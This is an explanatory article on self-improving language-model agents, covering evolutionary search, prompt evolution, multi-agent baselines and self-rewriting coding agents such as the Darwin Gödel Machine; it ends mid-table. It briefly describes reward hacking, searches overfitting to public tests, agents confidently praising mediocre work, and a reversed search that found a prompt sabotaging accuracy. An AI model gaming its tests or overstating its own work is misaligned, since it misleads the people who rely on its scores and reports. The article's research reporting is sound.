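# How populations and teams of language-model agents improve over time

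## What can change in a language-model agent, and how a change is judged

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions and tools, so that it can act towards a goal. Given a faulty program, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if the error is still there, whereas a plain chatbot replies with advice.

Companies spend heavily to train the model inside an agent, but the agent can still improve afterwards. People can rewrite its instructions or software, or train the model somewhat further, and researchers now give much of that work to agents. In one main setting, they compare many variants of an agent and build new variants from the better ones. In the other, they have several agents work on the same task and look for ways to make the group work better.

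### The parts of an agent

The core of a language-model agent is the base model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model has no memory between calls and no loop of its own. It can request a test, but other software has to run it. That software is the harness, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control flow around the base model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the same thing a scaffold, and some engineers use the two words for different layers. Any test of an agent covers the base model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a better score alone does not show which of them improved.

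A population is a set of agent or model variants that researchers compare, select and vary. Its members don't need to communicate. A team is several agents working on one task, at the same time or in turn. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts to subagents. A population can also consist of whole teams.

### Four places to store an improvement

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests how well agents fix software bugs by giving them reported faults from popular Python projects. A repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Suppose an agent often fails because it edits the first suspicious line it finds, without checking that the line causes the fault.

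The easiest remedy is to add an instruction telling the agent to reproduce the fault with a short script before it edits anything, but the model may not follow it. A change to the program code is harder to bypass, such as a new step in the harness that runs the project's tests after every edit and feeds the failures back to the model. Agents can also keep shared records. After a repair, the agent writes a note, perhaps that the date tests in this project fail unless the time zone is set, and it and other agents search these notes before their next task. Developers can also change the model weights, the numbers inside the neural network, by training the base model on records of successful repairs until it reproduces faults first without being told to.

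Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). They describe weight updates as slower and more stable, with gains that carry across many tasks, and harness edits as faster and easier to undo. What the agent holds only in working memory belongs to neither, because it disappears when the task ends. Some recent experiments let the agent choose which to change. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, the agent is told to improve "the model-harness pair" and may train the model, modify the harness, or do both.

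### Propose, test, keep or discard

Most of the methods repeat the same loop. They propose a change to the current agent, test the changed version, and then keep or discard it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a diagnosis before the proposal, in which a person or a system works out where the agent falls short. For the bug-fixing agent, that could mean having another model read fifty failed repairs.

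The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark or another model. The simplest loop keeps only the best version. Other loops store earlier variants in an archive and make new ones from any of them, because a variant with a middling score can still have good descendants. A variant and its ancestors form a lineage. The *RSI-Env* instructions tell the agent to inspect its lineage and past experiments at the start of each round so that it doesn't repeat finished work.

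The weak point is the test, because a change can raise the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. Even when the test measures the right thing, useless changes can raise the score by luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) works out what happens when no proposed change helps. If the original agent and 99 useless variants each get one noisy score, and a variant is accepted whenever it beats the best score so far, the second score is a new record with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on down to 1/100. These probabilities add up to about 4.2 accepted variants on average. With normally distributed noise, the best score ends up about 2.5 standard deviations above the original one on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the score rises by about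 five points even though no variant is better than the original agent.

Real loops do not fit this model exactly, because errors on a shared set of tasks are correlated. The remedy is still a held-out test, which uses tasks that were not used to select or train the candidate.

### Where the loop comes from

Varying programs and keeping the better ones is a much older idea than language models. In genetic programming, which developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers kept a population of small programs, scored each one, and bred the next generation by random mutation and by swapping pieces between parents. Ren and colleagues trace a self-referential version to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work, in which evolution could act on the learning procedure as well as on the solutions. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, modified its own rules of thumb, though it relied heavily on its user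 to weed out the bad ones. These systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where useful changes are rare, whereas a language model can propose edits that at least make sense.

The strictest standard for keeping a change comes from a theoretical design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains axioms about its own code, hardware and measure of success, along with a routine that searches for proofs. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the search routine, but only after proving that switching to the new code now leads to higher expected future reward than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching further and finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available within the machine's limits.

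A Gödel machine has to pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because time runs out. That rules out nearly every change to the bug-fixing agent, because nobody has axioms that can prove that one more sentence of instructions will make a neural network fix more bugs. Methods for language-model agents therefore use tests instead of proofs, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

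Population-based training applies selection by measurement to neural networks. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that trains dozens of networks in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the size of its step at each update. The method periodically compares each network's recent score with the others'. In one version, it replaces the weights and settings of a network in the bottom 20% with those of a random network in the top 20%, then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 and resumes training. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the resulting family trees, with a branch wherever one network had copied another.

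On a set of 3D game levels, a population of 40 networks reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of networks and training steps. Populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results. A translation experiment in the same paper shows why the held-out test matters. The quality score rose by 0.52 points (23.71 to 24.23) on the texts that guided selection, but by 0.35 (22.30 to 22.65) on the test set. Some of that difference may come from the texts themselves, but selection on a noisy score would also be expected to produce a larger gain on the texts used for selection.

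Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) later built a version of population-based training that makes no assumptions about the model or its training method, and used it to train a speech generator. They describe it in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*. However, population-based training as Jaderberg and colleagues ran it changes weights and numerical settings but not code. Researchers later used language models to extend the same cycle to text and programs.

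### Three claims that people run together

"The agent improved itself" can mean that it scores higher on tasks, that it does so without losing old abilities, or that it has become better at finding further improvements. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats these as separate criteria, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent used to solve 40 of 100 held-out bugs and now solves 50. That supports the claim about task scores, provided both versions had the same budget. It does not show that the agent kept its old abilities, since it may now solve fifteen new bugs but fail on five it used to solve. An average over all tasks hides such losses, so Anthropic separates capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and leave room to improve, from regression tests, which use tasks the agent already handles and should keep a pass rate close to 100%.

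The claim about further improvements is the hardest to establish. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), another survey, notes that a system can produce better agents each round while its method of producing them stays the same. Chen and colleagues call the part of the system that proposes changes the "improver". They describe a swap test that compares the agents an early improver and a late one produce from the same starting agent with the same budget.

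Watching a single run is not enough to tell whether an improver has got better, because its gains also depend on the agent it starts from. In their example, two starting agents, A and B, both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the early improver works on A and the late one on B, the late one looks eight times as good, though the two are equally capable. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the agent is already near its ceiling.

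Few studies run this test. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found 26 that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget.

### What a team or population has to beat

What a result means depends on the baseline. For example, if a team of eight agents beats a single agent that gets one try, the result shows very little, because the team may have used eight times as much compute.

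One baseline for judging a team is its strongest member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On 100 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, the team got 28% right and its best single member got 29%. The teams at least matched their average member, so comparing them with the average would have made the discussion look useful. The team reached 36% when told which member had the most expertise on each question, but a deployed team does not usually have that information.

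Another baseline is a single agent with matched compute, meaning the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the same money. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one agent answering once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and take a vote. In one of those studies, over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote over five answers 74.7%. Those five answers were the opening round of the debate, so the vote also used fewer tokens.

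Matching compute takes some care, because agents in a debate also pay to read each other. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds, and answers make up a share *r* of the tokens in one ordinary attempt, the debate costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r*

separate attempts. Five agents over two rounds make ten calls. With *r* at one half, they use the tokens of twenty attempts.

The size of the token budget can reverse the result. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that with 1,000 thinking tokens, one agent beat a sequential team, 55.1% to 50.7%, on questions that need several facts. With 100 tokens, the team led, 46.2% to 33.3%. How the single agent uses its budget matters too. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a bug-fixing agent built on a 2024 model solved 33.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with 2.3 million tokens. Restarting it repeatedly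 until it had used 29 million tokens did not improve that score. Ten separate attempts, with a model picking the best, took 40 million tokens and reached 37.8%. A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent its best strategy as well as a larger budget.

The most demanding baseline is a perfect choice among independent attempts. Suppose the bug-fixing agent is right 30% of the time. It fails once with probability 0.7, and fails eight independent times in a row with probability 0.7^8, which is about 0.06. So the chance of at least one correct repair in eight tries is

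1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 0.94.

A team that scores above this level has produced correct answers that none of its members would have produced separately. In the exam experiment of Pappu and colleagues, at least one of the four models was right on 47.5% of the questions, but the team scored only 28%, so it answered many questions wrong that at least one member had answered correctly.

The 94% figure assumes that the agent has the same 30% chance of fixing every bug. If it always fixes 30 bugs out of 100 and never fixes the other 70, eight tries still yield 30%. Real tasks fall between these two cases. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let an early open model attempt real software faults up to 250 times each. The model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If its odds had been equal on every task, it would have solved about 75% with only eight attempts.

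Someone must still recognise the correct repair, because a random pick from the eight tries is right 30% of the time, the same as a single try. Where tests can check every attempt, as with many software faults, more attempts lead directly to more solved tasks. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems without an automatic checker. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Asking the agent to choose is also risky. In a note on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

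## Evolutionary search with a language model proposing the changes

In evolutionary search, a language model edits earlier attempts, mostly ones that scored well, whereas repeated sampling starts every attempt from the same place. Each attempt is a piece of text, usually a program or a prompt (the instructions that a model receives). The program is often a solution to an outside problem, such as a rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre, in which case the search leaves the agent itself unchanged. The search changes the agent when it produces a new prompt or new harness code.

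### One generation

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind with a typical cycle. The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. Each generation then has five steps:

1. The software draws a parent program from the archive, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
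2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. The model replies with an edit, usually a list of passages to find and the code to put in their place.
4. The software applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores.

In an illustration from the paper, the evolving program trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The language model adds more blocks to the network, which has only three, and swaps the training algorithm for one that discourages large weights, to limit overfitting.

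The random mutations of genetic programming would rarely produce such an edit, because it changes several lines that have to be consistent with each other and draws on what the model learned about image classifiers in training. The model can also use text from the evaluator. If a program crashes, random mutation can use only the score of zero, whereas a model that receives the error message can often fix the faulty line.

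In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much detailed feedback helps. They used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contest problems with no known exact solution, where better programs earn more points. The model's next edit fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs when the feedback listed the result of each test case, with scores, run times and error messages, compared with 36% when it gave only a total score and the number of valid cases. Final scores were also lower with the less detailed feedback, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

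### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which paired a pretrained model with an automatic evaluator and surpassed the best known results on important mathematical problems. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, using millions of samples from a small model. Each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor.

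AlphaEvolve, its successor, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. The evaluator can run in stages, so that a program must pass small, easy tests before it gets the ones that need more compute. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of its own prompts, which it stores in a second archive.

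Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For many of these problems they evolved a search procedure rather than the answer itself. Each new procedure had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far, so early procedures made large gains and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method of 1969. (Some other methods use fewer than 49, but they do not work recursively on larger matrices.)

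The results inside Google are easier to put a value on. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scoring rule for assigning jobs to machines. Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across its data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle. Another evolved rule, for splitting up large matrix multiplications, made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months for such work. Gemini models proposed the edits, so the system slightly sped up the training of its own base models. But this was a single saving, and faster training does not by itself produce a model that proposes better edits.

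Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical tasks. One variant always gave the model the initial program instead of an evolved one. Others used only the small model, left out the background information in the prompt, stopped evolving the prompts, or let only one function change. Every variant did worse than the full system with the same compute. They ran each setting three times and showed the results as curves without exact figures.

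### Open successors and their budgets

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several open systems follow the same design. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) was designed to need fewer evaluations. When asked to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, it narrowly beat AlphaEvolve's result after trying 150 programs. It used 75 generations to design an agent for competition mathematics, 50 for each of ten contest problems, and 30 to find a better loss function for training a type of language model.

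Each of these evaluations can require a lot of computing. Each agent design for the mathematics task answered 30 questions three times, with up to ten model calls per question. The 75 designs therefore required 6,750 attempts and up to 67,500 calls. For the loss function, every evaluation meant training a model with 556 million parameters on more than two billion tokens. In the contests, ShinkaEvolve had a head start because it began with strong programs from another agent, which it improved by about 2.3% on average.

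Later systems changed different parts of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports beating ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve) on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Most of these systems produce each candidate with one model request, but in *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent runs its own experiments on a program before submitting it for formal evaluation. A much simpler system, in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), keeps one champion program and makes one model call per iteration. It broke ten records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, for $28.

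The number of evaluations is a poor measure of cost. In *ExpEvolve* (2026), for instance, the budget covers evaluated programs but not the model calls that propose and judge ideas. Xu and colleagues counted every token instead. Their own system, FlashEvolve, tested about 41 programs per contest problem within 600,000 tokens, for roughly four dollars.

### Evolving prompts

*Promptbreeder* (2023) applied the same idea to prompts. Each member of its population typically contained two prompts for the task and a "mutation-prompt", an instruction for rewriting them. The task prompts and mutation-prompts both evolved, so the way changes were made also changed during the search.

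GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of what happened during each attempt. It takes a prompt from its pool, runs the agent on a small batch of training tasks, and records the reasoning, tool calls, outputs and any comments from the evaluator. A model then reads this record, works out which instructions led to the failures, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

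One of the test systems answered questions that need facts from several documents. The original prompt for its second search was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The evolved prompt was about a page long and told the model to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

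Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts in a group more likely. They tested both on six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The untrained system averaged 45.2. GRPO raised the average to 48.9 using 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a task) per benchmark, and GEPA raised it to 54.9 using 1,839 to 7,051. GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts rather than to learn from failures. It beat GRPO on five benchmarks but lost on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, by 32 to 38.

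The comparison shows that prompts can improve quickly when each attempt takes a lot of time or computation. It is weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning, because GRPO barely learned some of the tasks, gaining one point on one benchmark and falling a point below the untrained system on another. GRPO also learned from scores alone, while GEPA had the evaluator's comments. An evolved prompt can also be used with another model. Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0 without further changes.

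### Keeping the archive varied

If every edit starts from the current best program, the archive soon fills with near-copies of it, so these systems keep some variants that are not the best overall.

One way to keep the population diverse is to divide it into islands. In ShinkaEvolve, the islands all start from the same program and evolve separately, with occasional migration between them. The best program on each island is not allowed to migrate, which keeps the islands from becoming alike. Another way, known as MAP-Elites, is to use a grid of niches. Each cell of the grid stands for a kind of program, such as short and fast or long and slow, and keeps the best program of that kind. A new program competes only with the program already in its cell. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both ideas, and OpenEvolve combines a grid with islands.

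ShinkaEvolve also has a novelty filter, which compares each proposed program with those already on the island before the evaluator runs. If a similarity score exceeds 0.95, another model checks whether the difference is meaningful, so the system can reject a near-copy without testing it. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that the similarity check helped a great deal and the second model helped only slightly.

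The choice of parents matters too. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules gives each program the weight

σ(λ(*F* − *m*)) × 1/(1 + *N*),

where *F* is its score, *m* the median score on the island and *N* the number of children it already has. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. A program with the median score and no children has weight 0.5. One far above the median with nine children has a weight of about 0.1, so the search picks it only a fifth as often.

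GEPA uses Pareto selection, which compares candidates task by task instead of by their average. Suppose three prompts have these scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

GEPA first collects every prompt with the top score on at least one task. A and C share the top score on task 1, A leads on task 2 and B leads on task 3, so all three qualify. It then drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning the other scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA drops C. It keeps B, which has the same mean as C, because no other prompt solves task 3. GEPA then picks the next parent with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each remaining prompt has the top score, which gives A 2/3 and B 1/3.

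At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest mean score, so B is useful only if prompts descended from it also do well on the other tasks. In a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, Pareto selection improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. With Pareto selection, one lucky answer can keep a poor prompt in the pool when scores are noisy.

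### Costly, vague and noisy evaluators

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single program, but few users can afford to do this for many programs. Lange and colleagues stopped their loss-function search after 30 iterations because training a model for each candidate was expensive. AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that require experiments by hand.

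An evaluator that takes little compute can still leave out something the user wants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer the search towards valid solutions. The search works equally well for a harmful goal. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to make it look for instructions that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included stray facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%.

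Noisy scores also lead to wrong choices. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), programs ran in parallel and competed for the same hardware, which disturbed their scores. Later validation ranked the programs differently several times. Gideoni, Risi and Gal found a similar problem in the search for mathematics agents in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). The search methods chose designs after three evaluations each, and all the chosen designs did worse on the test set than a plain majority vote over several answers. After ten further evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's design and one from random sampling were indistinguishable.

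Searches can also overfit to the test cases that guide them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored contest programs on hidden cases and found that two of four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its score on the public cases rose.

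### Searches that stall

Pelleriti and colleagues also analyzed 121 search runs of 100 iterations each. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. This share grew as the run went on in 118 of the 121 runs. One remedy is to keep a record of failures. SkillOpt, a method for improving an agent's written skills, stores rejected edits to discourage the model from proposing them again, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026).

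The final program was typically six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems, so most of the budget went to branches that did not contribute to it. Edits most often changed numerical settings, but changes to the structure of the algorithm were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimisation method and 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the final result of the whole run. For such tasks, it may be better to stop the language model early and tune the settings with a method that needs less compute.

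A search can also settle too early on a bad starting point. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs because it kept building on a program that passed none of the public tests. ShinkaEvolve's contest programs likewise stayed close to the ones it began with. It is unclear how much restarting from scratch helps. In the least-squares study, using one long ShinkaEvolve run or splitting it into ten shorter ones worked best on the hardest type of problem, but other ways of dividing the run did nearly as well.

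### Would repeated sampling do as well?

In AlphaEvolve's ablation, the variant that always edited the initial program did worse than the full system. Lange and colleagues found the same on circle packing, where their way of choosing parents also beat a greedy search. Studies from 2026 covered more problems with matched budgets and were less favourable to evolution.

Gideoni and colleagues took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave every method $20 and the same basic prompt. Asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Another method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asked for more. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of the individual results may be luck. Independent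 sampling lost on circle packing, which suggests that the ShinkaEvolve ablation used a problem that suits evolution.

The problem setup mattered more than the search method. With expert hints in its prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs, but with minimal hints it did so in only one. On another problem, where lower scores are better, every method had stopped at 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, every method, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482.

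Xu and colleagues ran the strictest comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 600,000 tokens for each of the 40 ALE-Bench problems. Their version of ShinkaEvolve had to pay for the archived programs in its prompts, which took up almost half of each prompt. It could therefore test far fewer programs than the simpler methods:

| Search method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
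| Independent programs, keeping the best | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 1402 |
| Separate attempts, each revised using feedback | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

The differences between the top two rows and between the bottom two are within the noise. Revising a program using test results clearly improved scores, but neither the archive nor FlashEvolve's additional rules, such as starting new attempts from the best program so far, brought a clear gain. Even with twice the token budget, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points below FlashEvolve in a related test.

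However, FlashEvolve's lead over independent sampling was not statistically clear on two other sets of problems, and with Gemini 3 Flash all the methods finished within 42 points of each other. Four dollars per problem is also a small budget for methods that may need time to build up a varied archive, so AlphaEvolve's longer searches could still benefit from one. At this scale, though, the gain comes from repeated testing and revising, and there is no evidence yet that keeping a population adds to it.

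Xu and colleagues also ran three of their searches with Gemini 3 Flash on a ten-problem subset of ALE-Bench, under a cap of five dollars per problem. Their best score was 1566. The highest published score for that model under the same cap was 1790. It came from an agent whose own code a stronger model had rewritten over 85 rounds, and the cap did not include the cost of those rounds.

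## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent edits program files, and its own harness is a set of program files. Researchers can therefore give an agent the repository that holds its code and ask it to improve that code. The new version of the agent can then make later changes, so a better editing tool may help with the next edit as well as with the test tasks. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, most of the software that proposes changes stays the same during the search. All the systems in this section change only the harness and keep the base model frozen.

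### The best agent makes the next edit

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a simple version of this loop. They scored each new agent on several benchmarks and stored its code and results in an archive. The best agent so far then looked through the archive, chose an improvement and wrote it into the code.

"Best" took account of cost and speed. Success had a weight of 0.5, and low cost (up to $10 per problem) and low running time (up to 300 seconds) had 0.25 each. A problem solved for $2 in 120 seconds therefore earned

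0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85.

A failed attempt with the same cost and time still earned 0.35, so an edit that only made the agent faster could win.

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Later versions added tools that edit selected lines and a tool that finds where a function is defined. Over 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, success on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The run cost about $7,000. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit probably lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing. With a longer limit, the starting agent might have scored higher and improved less.

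Scores also fluctuated, with 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12, 13 and 14. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the loop produced little improvement because the reasoning model inside the agent already did well alone. When the first suggestions were poor, such as caching open files, later ones tended to be variations on them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid getting stuck in this way by letting old agents, including those with mediocre scores, become parents again. Its name comes from Schmidhuber's proof-based design.

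The search starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for displaying, creating or overwriting whole files. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive and usually one task that this parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the hidden tests and their results. It must then propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a GitHub issue. The parent then receives this issue as an ordinary task, with its own repository as the code to change.

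The agent does not diagnose its own failures, although Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why it could not. In some of the SWE-bench rounds, the designers replaced the failed task with a goal they had written, such as stopping the agent from submitting patches with no code changes. Zhang and colleagues also inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the hidden tests.

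The new agent then takes increasingly large tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since running 60 tasks cost about $350.

A new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a repository, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), the instructions for diagnosing failures are also fixed and designed for coding benchmarks, which limits what the system can do in other fields.

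### Choosing a parent

The rule favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent gets the weight

*w* = σ(10(*α* − 0.5)) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks it solves, *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). ShinkaEvolve's rule has the same form, but it compares each score with the median on the island instead of with 0.5. The chance of being chosen is an agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, it works out like this:

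| Agent | Score | Working children | σ | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 18% |
| B | 50% | 5 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 31% |
| C | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 51% |

B has the best score, but its five children have cut its weight to a sixth of its original value. Without children, B would have a 73% chance of being chosen as a parent. A solves few tasks but is still chosen almost one time in five. Broken children do not count, so a parent loses no weight when an edit fails completely.

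### What the search found

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making one new agent per round. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent.

They also ran it on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents, but the cheaper o3-mini did the exercises. The score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small set that guided the search. Since the starting scores were about equal, the gain was probably larger on the small set because agents were selected using its noisy scores.

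The best agent's changes to its code would be familiar to programmers. It can now display a range of lines and replace one passage of text without rewriting the whole file. It also checks its own patch and starts again if the patch is empty or changes only test files, making at most three attempts in total. Later versions write several solutions and use another model to pick the best.

Retries and multiple solutions use extra compute, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the first one. The rise from 20% to 50% was therefore not measured at equal compute. Letting the starting agent try several times might have produced some of the same gain.

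The scores are now out of date. In April 2025, OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with an agent that used a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset before any self-modification. A newer base model can thus produce a larger gain than 80 rounds of harness editing did.

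### Do the changes work elsewhere?

An evolved harness could be useful only with the model and tasks it was evolved on. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the base model or the benchmark without any further search:

| Search used | Then tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
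| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search had not seen any Polyglot exercises, but it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. This is the best evidence that the search found real improvements and not just lucky scores.

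The agent from the Polyglot search helped other models much less. With either version of Claude, it solved about three more exercises out of 225. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored higher in the starting harness (32.0%) than o3-mini did in the evolved one (30.7%), so many of the changes may only have made up for difficulties specific to o3-mini.

Transfer between programming languages worked better. A search that used only Python exercises produced an agent that did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on all six languages.

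### How much does the archive contribute?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the archive is essential. They ran three reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
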